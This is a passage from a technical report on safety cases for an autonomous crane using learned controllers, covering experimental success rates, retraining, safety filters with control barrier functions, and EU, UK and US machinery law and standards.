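Published experiments on learned controllers involve far fewer lifts than this, and far more failures.

The recent experiment with loads closest in weight to the castings used boulders. In *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators*, Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues (2025) trained a controller in simulation to pick up boulders with the ordinary bucket of a 12-tonne excavator. The boulders were 0.4 to 0.7 m across, or roughly 80 to 450 kg if they were fairly round. In 40 field trials the controller succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 83% for human operators. With so few trials, its true success rate could be from about 53% to 83%, so the experiment does not establish how much better people are. A person also had to mark each boulder in the camera image first.

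In *SwingRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller on a robot arm that lowered a 6 kg block hanging from four cables. The block's sockets had to fit over four upright pins while a blower provided wind. The controller succeeded 90% of the time on the real rig, though it had not been trained on it. In the hardest simulation, with strong gusts and missing camera images, it succeeded 69.5% of the time, at least 60 percentage points more than any method they compared it with.

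The design of that controller may be more useful to a safety case than its score. A conventional program damps the swing and controls the descent, and the network can add only limited corrections. The network can slow the descent but cannot reverse it or bypass the conditions for starting it. The owner can therefore argue about the worst the network could do without knowing how often it makes mistakes.

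Some tests of learned or data-driven control use a small model or no machine at all. *Behavioral Data-Driven Optimal Trajectory Generation for Rotary Cranes* (2026) uses a 1:9 scale crane with a 1 kg load. A model this small is reasonable for studying swing, which depends mainly on rope length, but it provides little evidence about gripping or braking a 200 kg casting. *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) mentions an earlier excavator controller that was evaluated using recordings and simulated motion.

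#### General-purpose robot models

Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction, and produce robot movements. Their developers often run only 10 to 20 trials per task or setting, as in *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026). In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model took a carrot out of a pot in all ten trials, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. *H-VLA* (2026) reports 228 trials for each of three models. Even a perfect score would only rule out failure rates above about 1.3% at the same confidence level.

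Most success rates are well below 100%. In *LM-X* (2026), the new model succeeded in 73.5% of trials on seven real tasks, with 20 trials per task, while two other models succeeded in 50.7% and 36.4%.

Unfamiliar objects and surroundings usually make matters worse, though by varying amounts:

- The comparison model in *DAM-VLA* (2026) fell only from 65.7% to 60.0% when the researchers introduced new backgrounds, objects and distractions.
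- A simpler learned controller in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) fell from 18% to 8%. It never managed to put a bowl on a coaster in five familiar trials but did so once in five unfamiliar ones, which shows how much chance affects such small tests.
- In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), the VLA model π0.5 succeeded about 24% of the time on tasks absent from its training. On tasks it had trained on, its success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, so an overall average would say little about any particular job.

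How a person specifies the target can affect a controller's performance as much as the object itself. In a simulated test in *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation* (2026), a coloured-in area of the image marked which of four blocks to pick up. The controller picked the right block 96% of the time, but only 0–2% of the time when the researchers corrupted the marking. The safety case for a crane that depends on a similar marking needs evidence about whatever produces the marking, as well as about the controller.

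Failure in these experiments often means that the robot missed the object or chose the wrong one, and neither mistake would make it drop a casting. A controller that handles twelve types of casting all year should also do much better than a general model in a new kitchen. But even if it failed a thousand times less often than a robot with a 10% failure rate, it would still fail once in 10,000 lifts, which is ten times the target rate.

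### When the evidence expires

Test results apply to a particular network on a particular machine in particular conditions. A change to any of these can make them invalid:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The old network's test results | All verification tests |
| New gripper | The link between the grip point and a secure grip | Pull tests and trial lifts with bad grips |
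| Worn motors | The stopping times and forces assumed in training | Stop tests with a full load |
| Changed lighting | The network's accuracy on camera images | Verification pictures in the new light |
| New site | The mix of castings, and where people walk | The hazard analysis, then the data requirements and tests |

Retraining is the most serious problem for statistical claims. If the owner retrains the network every month, each version makes only about 4,200 lifts. Even if no load is dropped, those lifts cannot show that the drop rate is below about 70 per 100,000. Combining the lifts of all the versions would require an argument that the versions behave alike, which is hard to make if retraining was meant to change their behaviour.

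Some of the repetition can be quick. The network chooses a grip from a picture, so the team can run a new version on thousands of stored pictures in minutes and compare its choices with the labels. Stored pictures are less useful for testing a learned movement controller, because each movement changes what the camera sees next.

ONR does not expect complete revalidation after every change; its 2026 report recommends assessing what the change could affect and using that to decide how much to repeat. Moving a network to a new use always requires a new assessment, although lessons from the old use can speed it up. The 2023 group advised owners to assume existing training data are inadequate for a new use unless they can show otherwise. It also suggested that some tests normally done at the manufacturer's factory may have to be done on site, under real lighting and temperature conditions.

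A locked network can still perform worse as its surroundings change. Counting drops is a poor way to notice this, because a machine that meets the target drops only one casting every two years. Failed trial lifts are much more frequent. If the controller chooses 1 bad grip in 1,000, the trial lift should catch about one a week. An alarm set to sound at five failed trial lifts in one week would go off by chance about once in six years. If bad grips became ten times as common, the alarm would very probably sound within the first week. If they tripled, the alarm would take about six weeks on average, so the owner should also look at the monthly totals.

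### Can a learned component carry a safety claim?

The 2023 group concluded that no numerical claim could be made for a learned controller. ONR's 2026 report mentions research that also found that nobody yet has a suitable way to assure safety where AI failures would have significant consequences. The same research found that AI can still be useful in many nuclear applications if conventional technology supports it.

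*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines HAZOP with fault trees to work out how likely a learned component is to contribute to an accident. AMLAS also leads to claims about a learned component, such as a 95% detection rate for stop signs, but Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety claims from claims about reliability alone.

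The main disagreement is about inputs unlike the training data. If the owner knows how often each kind of casting arrives and how often the controller fails on each, they can easily calculate the overall failure rate. But nobody can easily say how often something entirely new will arrive. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a report for ONR, leaves the frequency of failures out of its risk ratings for this reason. The difficulty is probably smaller in a factory with one foundry and twelve types of casting than on a public road, so a numerical claim may become reasonable for the crane sooner than for a car.

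Adelard rates the risk by how seriously a failure would affect safety and how easily ordinary monitors could detect it. A trial lift makes many rim grips detectable, which would lower the rating without improving the network. Adelard also proposes introducing AI in stages, starting with uses that pose minimal risk. The last stage allows tightly constrained AI in safety-critical roles, so the proposal does not permanently rule out safety claims for a learned controller.

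A fair objection to assuming that the AI always fails is that the owner gets no credit for improving it, because a controller that chooses a bad grip once in 10 lifts is treated the same as one that does so once in 10,000. Nobody assumes that human riggers always fail, even though rigging errors caused all three drops of very heavy loads at nuclear plants. But a rigger who sees oil on a casting can stop and ask about it, which a network may not do.

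The choice matters most when the owner decides which barriers to build. An owner who assumes any grip could fail would install the tray and use the 3,000 test lifts to decide whether the crane is good enough to start work. An owner who relies on the 1-in-1,000 figure might leave the tray out to save money. If a bad update later makes the figure wrong, the crane will lose some production if it has the tray, but may drop castings from 2 m if it doesn't.

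## Software that corrects unsafe commands

A short program can recognise some dangerous commands before the machine carries them out. If the learned controller drives the example crane at full speed towards the end of its permitted travel, the program can calculate that the crane will not stop in time and slow it down. Engineers call such a program a safety filter. It sits between the learned controller and the motors, passes safe commands unchanged, and alters or replaces the rest.

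The filter helps a safety case in the same way as the load limit does. Engineers only have to check the filter, whatever commands the network outputs and however often its owner retrains it.

### Switching, shielding and looking ahead

Simplex, a design from the 1990s, pairs the complicated controller with a simple backup that engineers have verified. A switch hands over to the backup if the machine is about to reach a state from which the backup could not recover. On the example crane, the backup might just brake at 1 m/s². If the crane is moving at 0.9 m/s with 0.5 m left, it can still stop, because it needs only 0.41 m. But if the switch acts only every 0.1 seconds, it has to hand over now, because the learned controller could accelerate at 0.5 m/s² until the next check, when the crane would need 0.45 m to stop and have only 0.41 m left.

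A shield checks separate steps, such as "lift", "travel" and "open", instead of speeds and forces. Engineers write the rules in logic, and a program searches a model of the machine for the states from which the machine can always keep following them. The shield then blocks any command that could lead out of those states. The rule for opening the gripper does not need this search, because the machine can check it at the moment of opening. A rule that a slipping casting must reach a set-down place within five seconds does need it. A crane breaks no rule by entering a bay whose only set-down place is full, but if the casting then slips, the crane cannot set it down in time. A shield would stop the crane at the entrance to the bay.

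A predictive filter simulates the proposed movement followed by a stop. If the whole sequence is safe, the machine begins the movement. If not, it carries out the last stop that passed the check. Some filters search for the nearest acceptable command instead of just accepting or rejecting the proposed one.

A short look-ahead can be misleading unless the simulation ends in a state where the machine can stay safe. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm moving a heavy object past an obstacle. A controller that planned 0.24 seconds ahead avoided the obstacle in 53% of runs, and one that planned 0.6 seconds ahead did so in 84%. Requiring each 0.24-second plan to end in a state that a trained network rated as safe raised the shorter planner's success rate to 80%.

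### The control barrier condition

Control barrier functions do without a simulated future. They turn safety into a limit on the command at each moment.

Let x be the state of the machine and u the command. For a travelling crane, x is its position and speed, and u is an acceleration. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0, and the filter has to keep the machine in it.

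The distance d left before the travel limit looks like a natural choice for h. But a crane moving at 2 m/s with 10 cm left would count as safe, although nothing could stop it in time. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed towards the limit and a is the deceleration the brakes can deliver. With 0.5 m left and 1 m/s² of braking, h reaches zero at

v = √(2 × 1 × 0.5) = 1 m/s

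so that is the speed limit at that point.

The filter also needs a rule for how quickly h may fall. If h could never fall, the crane could never approach the limit at all. The control barrier condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero:

ḣ ≥ −γh

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant, in units of 1/second. If h falls as fast as this allows, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−γt), where h(0) is its starting value and t is time. That curve gets closer to zero without crossing it. Any slower fall stays above the curve, so a machine that starts in the safe set remains there. For h to be a control barrier function, every state in the safe set must offer at least one command that meets the condition.

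On the crane, d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u. This gives ḣ = −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

At the boundary, where h = 0, this means u ≤ −a, or full braking. The crane can always brake this hard, as long as the value of a is correct.

Suppose the crane is moving at 0.8 m/s with 0.5 m left, so h is 0.18 m. With γ = 2, the highest permitted acceleration is −0.55 m/s². If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the filter makes the crane brake at 0.55 m/s² instead. With γ = 5, the crane could still speed up at up to about 0.13 m/s², but it would have to brake harder later.

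A machine with several motors has many safe commands to choose from, so the filter looks for the one nearest to the proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x), with u in U

Here u_L is the learned controller's command, and ‖u − u_L‖² is the sum of the squared differences between u and u_L. U is the set of commands the motors can carry out. The function f(x) describes how the state changes without any command, g(x) describes how much each command affects it, and ∇h(x) lists how h changes with each part of the state. The left side of the condition is ḣ written out. For the crane's single travel motor, the solution is the smaller of u_L and the limit above.

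Barjini, Bahari and Mattila (2026), in *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions*, applied six such conditions, covering a wall, a ceiling and the travel of two actuators, to a simulated heavy-duty arm with a conventional controller. When they deliberately commanded the arm to move beyond its limits, it exceeded them by up to 5.1 cm without the filter but stayed within all of them with it.

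Their h was the remaining distance, and the filter limited speeds, not accelerations. With their γ of 2, the example machine could also travel at 1 m/s with 0.5 m left, but to keep obeying the condition it would have to brake at 2 m/s², twice what it can manage. To allow for imperfect braking and tracking, Barjini and colleagues measured how far the arm's joint speeds differed from the commands, added 20%, and tightened every condition by that amount. The measurement came from the same simulated arm, so a real arm would need its own.

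### When the weight is wrong

Brakes supply a force, and the deceleration depends on the mass. Suppose the crane's travel brake supplies 240 N, and for simplicity ignore the swing and the mass of the crane itself. The brake slows a suspended mass of 240 kg at 1 m/s², but 300 kg at only 0.8 m/s². With 0.5 m left, the true speed limit is then

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89 m/s

A filter that still assumes a 240 kg load allows 1 m/s. The crane needs 62.5 cm to stop from that speed, so it passes the position limit at about 0.45 m/s and overshoots by 12.5 cm, even though the filter's code and the proof's mathematics contain no errors. If the crane's own moving parts weigh 500 kg and the brake is proportionately stronger, the error in the assumed load matters less, and the highest safe speed is 0.96 m/s.

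The trial lift rejects any load reading outside 230–250 kg, so the owner can design the filter for 250 kg and lose only 2% of the permitted speed. The guarantee then depends on the load sensor, which is easy to test. Without the trial lift, the filter would have to allow for every object the gripper might pick up.

The position of the load matters too. If the crane brakes from 1 m/s at 1 m/s² with 2 m of rope out, the casting swings about 36 cm past the crane's stopping point. A filter that keeps only the crane inside the limit would let the casting hit a wall just beyond it. *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) therefore sets separate limits for a simulated overhead crane and its swinging load. *Optimization-free Smooth Control Barrier Function for Polygonal Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a simulated container crane away from a moving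 obstacle. Software can also reshape commands so that they cause less swing. In *Mitigating Dynamic Tip-Over during Mobile Crane Slewing using Input Shaping* (2025), this method kept a scale-model mobile crane with a 0.5 kg load upright in every trial, but it does not check whether a command is safe.

### Experiments with uncertain loads

The clearest evidence that a filter can fail because its model is wrong comes from drones. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a drone flying between obstacles in changing wind, with a payload that made it 30% heavier than in the basic model. A filter that used the basic model kept the drone safe in 12 of 26 runs, and the drone never reached its goal. The paper's own filter compared the drone's latest movements with the predictions of 11,341 models, each with a different combination of wind, drag and extra mass, and used the best match.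 With this filter, the drone stayed safe and reached its goal in every run. The basic model had both the wind and the mass wrong, so the experiment does not show how much harm the error in mass did by itself.

In real flights with a weight swinging from a rope, the adaptive filter kept a small drone clear of an obstacle, while the fixed one did not. A crane could adapt similarly by comparing its actual braking with predictions for several masses, but a load sensor measures the mass before the crane starts moving.

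Wang and colleagues tested a real arm that carried 7.5 kg, although their safety calculations used a model with a 6.8 kg load. In ten trials per method, the arm avoided a virtual obstacle eight times with their predictive controller, four times with a safety filter and three times with neither. Ten trials are too few to show a difference between the last two results. The filter's results in simulation are a more informative comparison, because the same kind of filter was safe in 82–90% of simulated runs with similar planning horizons. Wang and colleagues report that the extra 0.7 kg did not affect their own method, but they did not repeat the trials with the correct weight. They also say that the method has no formal guarantee because its safety function is a trained network.

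An object's size can matter as much as its weight. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports simulations of an arm that carries objects near battery terminals. Hazards occurred in 26.9% of runs without a filter. With a filter, the rate was 9.4% when the terminals were up to 20 mm from their assumed positions, but 12.0% when the carried object was 10 mm larger or smaller than assumed. A crane filter that measures distance from the gripper would have a similar error when the crane carries an unusually long casting.

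*Decentralized Geometric Control for Cable-Suspended Payload Transport with Adaptive Mass Estimation* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of three drones carrying a 3 kg load on cables. Each drone estimated its share of the load as about 1.18 kg instead of 1 kg, mostly because its sensor also measured the weight of the cable. The cables swung beyond their 34° limit in sharp turns despite the safety filter. The filter uses a simpler model than the simulation, which has flexible cables, and its mathematical guarantee covers only one active limit at a time.

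The test closest to a real crane also involved a moving base. In *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes*, Daş, Welch and colleagues (2025) lowered a 4 cm wide pipe into a 5 cm opening while a platform rocked the scale-model crane from side to side once a second. The pipe entered the forbidden region around the opening under an ordinary safety constraint, but stayed out when the constraint included an extra allowance for disturbances, estimation errors and movement between control steps. The article gives no failure rate over repeated trials. To make the calculation fast enough, Daş and colleagues checked only a sample of possible errors, so the protection on the physical crane is weaker than the theorem's.

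### What filtering costs

A filter that always stops the machine would be safe, but the machine could do no work. How much a good filter interferes with the work depends largely on how it changes the commands.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested learned controllers on a real robot arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed a dummy face with a fork. Their predictive filter only slows or stops the arm along its intended path. On the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 80% of runs with this filter but in only 43% with a control barrier function, which pushed the arm aside. These detours often took the arm to positions missing from the training data, and the learned controller recovered poorly from them.

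This is a good reason to have the example machine's filter slow the crane along its route instead of steering it elsewhere. A detour could also take the casting over something missing from the hazard analysis.

Other experiments used VLA models. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes a filter that keeps several parts of an arm away from moving objects. In the table, "unsafe" means a broken safety limit in the first row, a collision in the second and a hazard near the terminals in the third.

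| Experiment | Unsafe runs without filter | Unsafe runs with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, average of four settings | 100% | 0% | 79% | 80% |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering* | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| *Runtime Safety Filtering*, object size wrong by 10 mm | 26.9% | 12.0% | 45.5% | 41.1% |

The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) treats the object in the gripper as part of the arm, which matters for any robot carrying something large. In simulation, it raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks.

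In these experiments, filters often reduced task success only slightly, but they were less impressive as safety barriers. Even SIL 1 requires a safety function to work more than nine times out of ten, which would reduce collisions by a factor of more than ten. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced them by a factor of almost nine, and the multi-link filter by a factor of 2.4. Römer and colleagues recorded no violations in about 120 filtered runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence. These robots also handled light objects, so the experiments did not test whether a sudden stop could make a robot drop a 200 kg load.

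### What the proof needs

The proof for a control barrier function holds only if the filter knows the machine's state, uses a correct model, acts in time and can rely on the motors and brakes. An engineer can allow for an error in any of these if its size has a known limit. The cost to the example machine would be:

| Allowance | Speed limit with 0.5 m left |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 m/s |
| Position reading wrong by up to 5 cm | 0.95 m/s |
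| Brakes respond after 0.1 seconds | 0.90 m/s |
| Suspended mass of up to 300 kg | 0.89 m/s |
| All three | 0.77 m/s |

A worn brake that delivers 80% of its force has the same effect as the 300 kg load. A model can even have the wrong mass for the robot itself. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the model of a real humanoid gave its mass as 96 kg, but the robot weighed 102 kg on a scale.

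Sometimes no command is safe. Suppose the example machine is lowering an oily casting at 1 m/s when a scanner detects a rack 10 cm below it. Stopping in 10 cm takes a deceleration of 5 m/s², but friction can hold the casting only up to about 4.2 m/s². Depending on how hard the hoist brakes, the casting will either slip out of the gripper or hit the rack.

When a filter failed to correct a command in AL-Sunni and colleagues' experiment, the program applied the original, unfiltered command. Three other adaptive filters in the comparison succeeded in only 62–88% of runs, and all their collisions followed such a failure. On the crane, a controlled stop at 4 m/s² would be a better default. The casting would still hit the rack, but at 0.45 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

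The proof also covers only the dangers written into h(x). A casting held by its rim has the same position and speed as one held properly, so the travel filter would stop it at the limit but do nothing about the grip. Including the distance to the nearest person in h(x) would not protect someone the scanner missed, because the filter would use the distance to the nearest person it had detected.

### When a filter counts as a barrier

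A travel filter could pass the earlier test of independence. It needs its own position sensor on the rails and must be as separate from the controller as an independent overload trip is. The crane must also brake if the filter stops responding. The filter's program is short enough for engineers to review line by line.

A safety case for a filter that corrects unsafe commands needs tests with deliberately bad commands. The experiments in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) included commands chosen to drive an arm into obstacles, and the filter kept the whole arm clear. But the filter had the positions of the obstacles in advance, so the tests provide little evidence of whether it would work if it had to locate them with a camera.

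Many filters for learned robots share much more with the controller. The one in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the controller's "attention", a measure of which parts of the image influence its output, to identify the object the robot is about to grasp. It then removes that object from the list of obstacles, since the robot has to touch what it picks up. But if the controller mistook a worker's glove for the target, the filter would remove the glove from the list.

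Other filters are trained networks. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes one for mobile robots that works from ordinary camera images. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), learned filters given the true state of the scene worked more reliably than image-based ones, which still had high collision rates on two tasks. A learned filter may well make a robot safer, but it needs the same kind of evidence as the learned controller, so it does not solve the problem that led the owner to add a filter.

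A supervisor can also respond to signs that the controller's information is poor. Negri proposes one for Amazon's warehouse robots that checks for unfamiliar images, failing sensors and slow processing. It has four levels of response, rather than just normal operation and an emergency stop. After detecting a problem, it must slow the robot to 0.5 m/s within two seconds. A robot that stayed at its top speed of 2 m/s for those two seconds would travel 4 m, so it would still need a fast stop to protect someone nearby.

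A filter that fails the test of independence can still reduce how often the real barriers have to act. Suppose the learned controller would overrun the travel limit 50 times a year, and a filter on the same computer prevents 49 of those overruns. The independent trip at the limit then has to act about once a year, so there are fewer hard stops and less wear. The owner should still design the trip for 50 overruns a year, because a faulty update to the shared computer could disable the filter.

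## What laws and standards require

The owner of the example machine might never have to write a safety case for it, even after fitting every barrier described so far. Most machinery law requires only a risk assessment and a technical file. Laws that require a safety case mainly cover especially dangerous sites, such as nuclear plants and offshore platforms.

### Safety cases and technical files

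The licence conditions for British nuclear sites require operators to produce safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies many of these conditions to lifting, though none is specifically about it. Condition 15, for example, requires periodic reviews, which should look for wear or corrosion that could invalidate the case. Condition 23 covers operating limits, such as the maximum load and permitted routes. The safety case should demonstrate that the risks of the whole lifting operation are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), usually by arguing either that a drop would do limited harm or that it is very unlikely.

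A factory crane sold in the European Union needs a technical file rather than a safety case. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires the file to list the safety requirements that apply to the machine, the measures that meet each one and, where appropriate, any remaining risks. The file also contains drawings, calculations and test results. If an autonomous machine relies on sensor data for safety, the file should describe the "capabilities and limitations of the system, data, development, testing and validation processes used".

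A manufacturer can supply all of this without an argument connecting it. The file for the example machine might contain the results of 3,000 test lifts and a drawing of the fence. The manufacturer would not have to explain why 3,000 lifts are enough, or say whether one cause could produce both a bad grip and an open gate. It must identify the hazards but need not argue that the list is complete. The file also describes the machine as sold, so it would not change if the owner later put a workbench under the route.

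An inspector can check a machine against a list of requirements fairly quickly. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union, and many of them would struggle to produce a safety case like those used in the nuclear industry. However, checking against a list doesn't require an argument that the machine is safe, and this gap matters most when the machine is unlike earlier ones.

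### European rules for lifting from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes machinery for nuclear installations if complying could undermine the installation's nuclear safety.

The manufacturer is responsible for complying, and anyone who builds a machine for their own use counts as its manufacturer. An owner who adds learned software to an existing crane may take on the same duties, because the European Union counts some digital changes as a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protection necessary, such as a scanner that requires changes to the crane's safety controls. If the change qualifies, the owner must assess the modified crane as if it were new.

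These are the main rules about loads, with their effect on the example machine. The figures for tests and ropes are general rules, not fixed values:

| Requirement | On the example machine |
|---|---|
| No "piece held by the machinery" may fall | The control system must not let the gripper drop a casting |
| Loads must not "creep dangerously or fall freely and unexpectedly", even if the power fails | A spring brake and self-locking jaws hold the casting |
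| Static test at 1.25 times the maximum load, and dynamic test at 1.1 times | 375 kg and 330 kg |
| Ropes that can hold five times the maximum load | 1,500 kg |
| Overload protection from 1,000 kg, or from an overturning moment of 40,000 Nm | Not required at 300 kg |
| Hold-to-run controls, unless there is no risk of collision | Difficult without a driver |

Both tests exceed the 290 kg setting of the machine's overload trip, so engineers have to bypass the trip or raise its limit, and somebody must check afterwards that it is back at 290 kg. The rope requirement does not cover every fault, since a load that falls until slack ropes catch it can pull harder than the requirement allows for.

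The specific rule on overload protection does not apply to a crane rated for 300 kg, even though a 300 kg load can easily kill someone. The manufacturer may still find through its risk assessment that the crane needs an overload trip, but someone who checked only the lifting rules would miss this.

The rule on hold-to-run controls is harder to satisfy. These controls move the machine only while someone keeps pressing them, so they can't be used without a driver. The exception allows automatic stops "at pre-selected positions" for movements with no risk of a collision. A crane that follows a fixed, fenced route between stored set-down places fits this exception fairly well, but one that chooses its own route among people does not. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the European Union allows a manufacturer to come as close to it as possible, but that hardly applies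 here because existing technology can fence a route.

### When learned software needs an outside assessor

The Machinery Regulation has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make such a machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.

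In the European Union, the maker of an ordinary goods crane can normally assess it without outside help, but an independent assessor, called a notified body, must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". If such a system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system.

On the example machine, a network that detects people and stops the crane performs a safety function. The network that chooses the grip does not, because gripping is part of the crane's ordinary work, not a protective measure. The software most likely to drop a casting might therefore not need outside assessment, while a camera system added to protect people would need it if it used machine learning. This makes some sense, since people rely on protective equipment when everything else has gone wrong, but only if that equipment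 is independent of the grip software.

It is also unclear whether a network counts as "self-evolving" if it stops learning before the machine is sold. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, thinks it does, because the network's behaviour still comes from learning. The preamble to the EU regulation offers some support for the opposite reading, because it describes machinery that "can learn to perform new actions", which a network that no longer learns cannot do.

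The European Commission is writing a non-binding guide that may clarify the matter. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had provisionally published four of its chapters by November 2026, but the editorial group had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Until that text is settled, the maker of a crane with a locked person detector would be wise to allow time and money for a notified body.

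### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including some safety components in products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on subjects such as training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

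| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including its own rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

The amended AI Act defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does, including any component "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety of persons". That could cover the neural network that chooses the robot's grip. But under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, such a component is high-risk only if the product also needs assessment by an outside body. A goods crane that its maker can assess alone would probably not have to meet the new requirements, unless it also had a person detector based on machine learning.

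EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* opposes removing machinery and its AI-powered safety components from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules, because workers can be seriously injured or killed if that AI fails.

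The new requirements may not apply until August 2028 because the amendment postponed them both for machinery and for products that remain directly under the AI Act, such as toys and passenger lifts. The move to the Machinery Regulation did not cause this delay, but it could lengthen it for machinery, because the Commission still has to write the machinery requirements and they will apply later if it finishes late. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's own rules offer some protection, but they contain little about the quality of training data.

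### Who is responsible when nobody is driving

British and American workplace law places most duties on the employer, so responsibility does not disappear along with the driver.

In Britain, the Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 (LOLER) require employers to have a competent person plan every lifting operation, to provide appropriate supervision, and to ensure that the lift is safe. A competent person must thoroughly examine a crane at least once a year, and lifting accessories every six months, unless a written scheme sets other intervals. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says that LOLER applies on nuclear sites in addition to the safety case.

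A competent person still has to plan the lifts, because a trained network does not count as one. One plan can cover many routine lifts, but nobody can approve each of the example machine's 50,000 grips in advance. The plan therefore has to set the operating envelope: which castings the crane may lift, where it may carry them and what it must check first. If the foundry starts delivering oilier castings than the plan allows for, a person has to revise the plan.

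British rules on selling machinery are based on the directive that the EU is replacing. In 2025 the government asked for views on the new EU rules and on continuing to accept machines with the European CE marking. Gowling WLG expects significant changes after the government's February 2026 response (*UK Machinery Legislation*, 2026).

American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA's rule for overhead cranes is more specific and is written for cranes with operators. The operator must not leave the controls while a load is suspended and must avoid carrying loads over people. When a load is close to the crane's rated load, the operator must also raise it a few inches and test the brakes, much like the example machine's trial lift. The rule defines an "automatic crane" as one that runs through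 preset cycles, which does not fit a machine that chooses its own grips and movements well.

An employer that cannot follow the rule as written can apply to OSHA for a permanent variance. The employer must prove that its method would protect workers as well as the rule does. This is probably the closest that ordinary American workplace law comes to requiring a safety case, although it applies only to employers that ask for an exception.

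### Standards for each kind of machine

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In Europe, a manufacturer who follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has officially listed, may presume that the machine meets the requirements that the standard covers. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, says that until such standards exist for the new regulation, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, should also consider the latest science and technology.

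| Standard | What it covers | Loads | Learned software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robot arms and the cells they work in | A loss of power must not make the gripper release a load dangerously | No special requirements |
| ISO 3691-4 (2023) | Driverless industrial trucks | The truck must stay stable and keep its load in place | No special requirements; person detection must normally reach PL d |
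| ANSI R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, with or without an arm | The robot must stay stable with its load and attachments | No special requirements |
| ISO 13849-1 (2023) | Safety functions of machines | No limits for particular loads | No method for giving a trained network a PL |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Safety functions in many industries | No limits for particular loads | Advises against AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above |

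ISO 10218 and R15.08 each have one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, because a safe robot can still be dangerous in the wrong place. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* explains that Part 2 of R15.08 requires organisations that deploy warehouse robots to assess each site before installation. Its example is a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in a New Jersey warehouse in 2018, after which 24 workers went to hospital. Checking the robot's stability and brakes would not have identified that hazard, which came from the contents of its load.

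The advice against AI in IEC 61508 applies only to software that uses AI to correct faults, and it predates most current machine learning methods. It does not provide a way to show that a trained network meets a safety integrity level (SIL).

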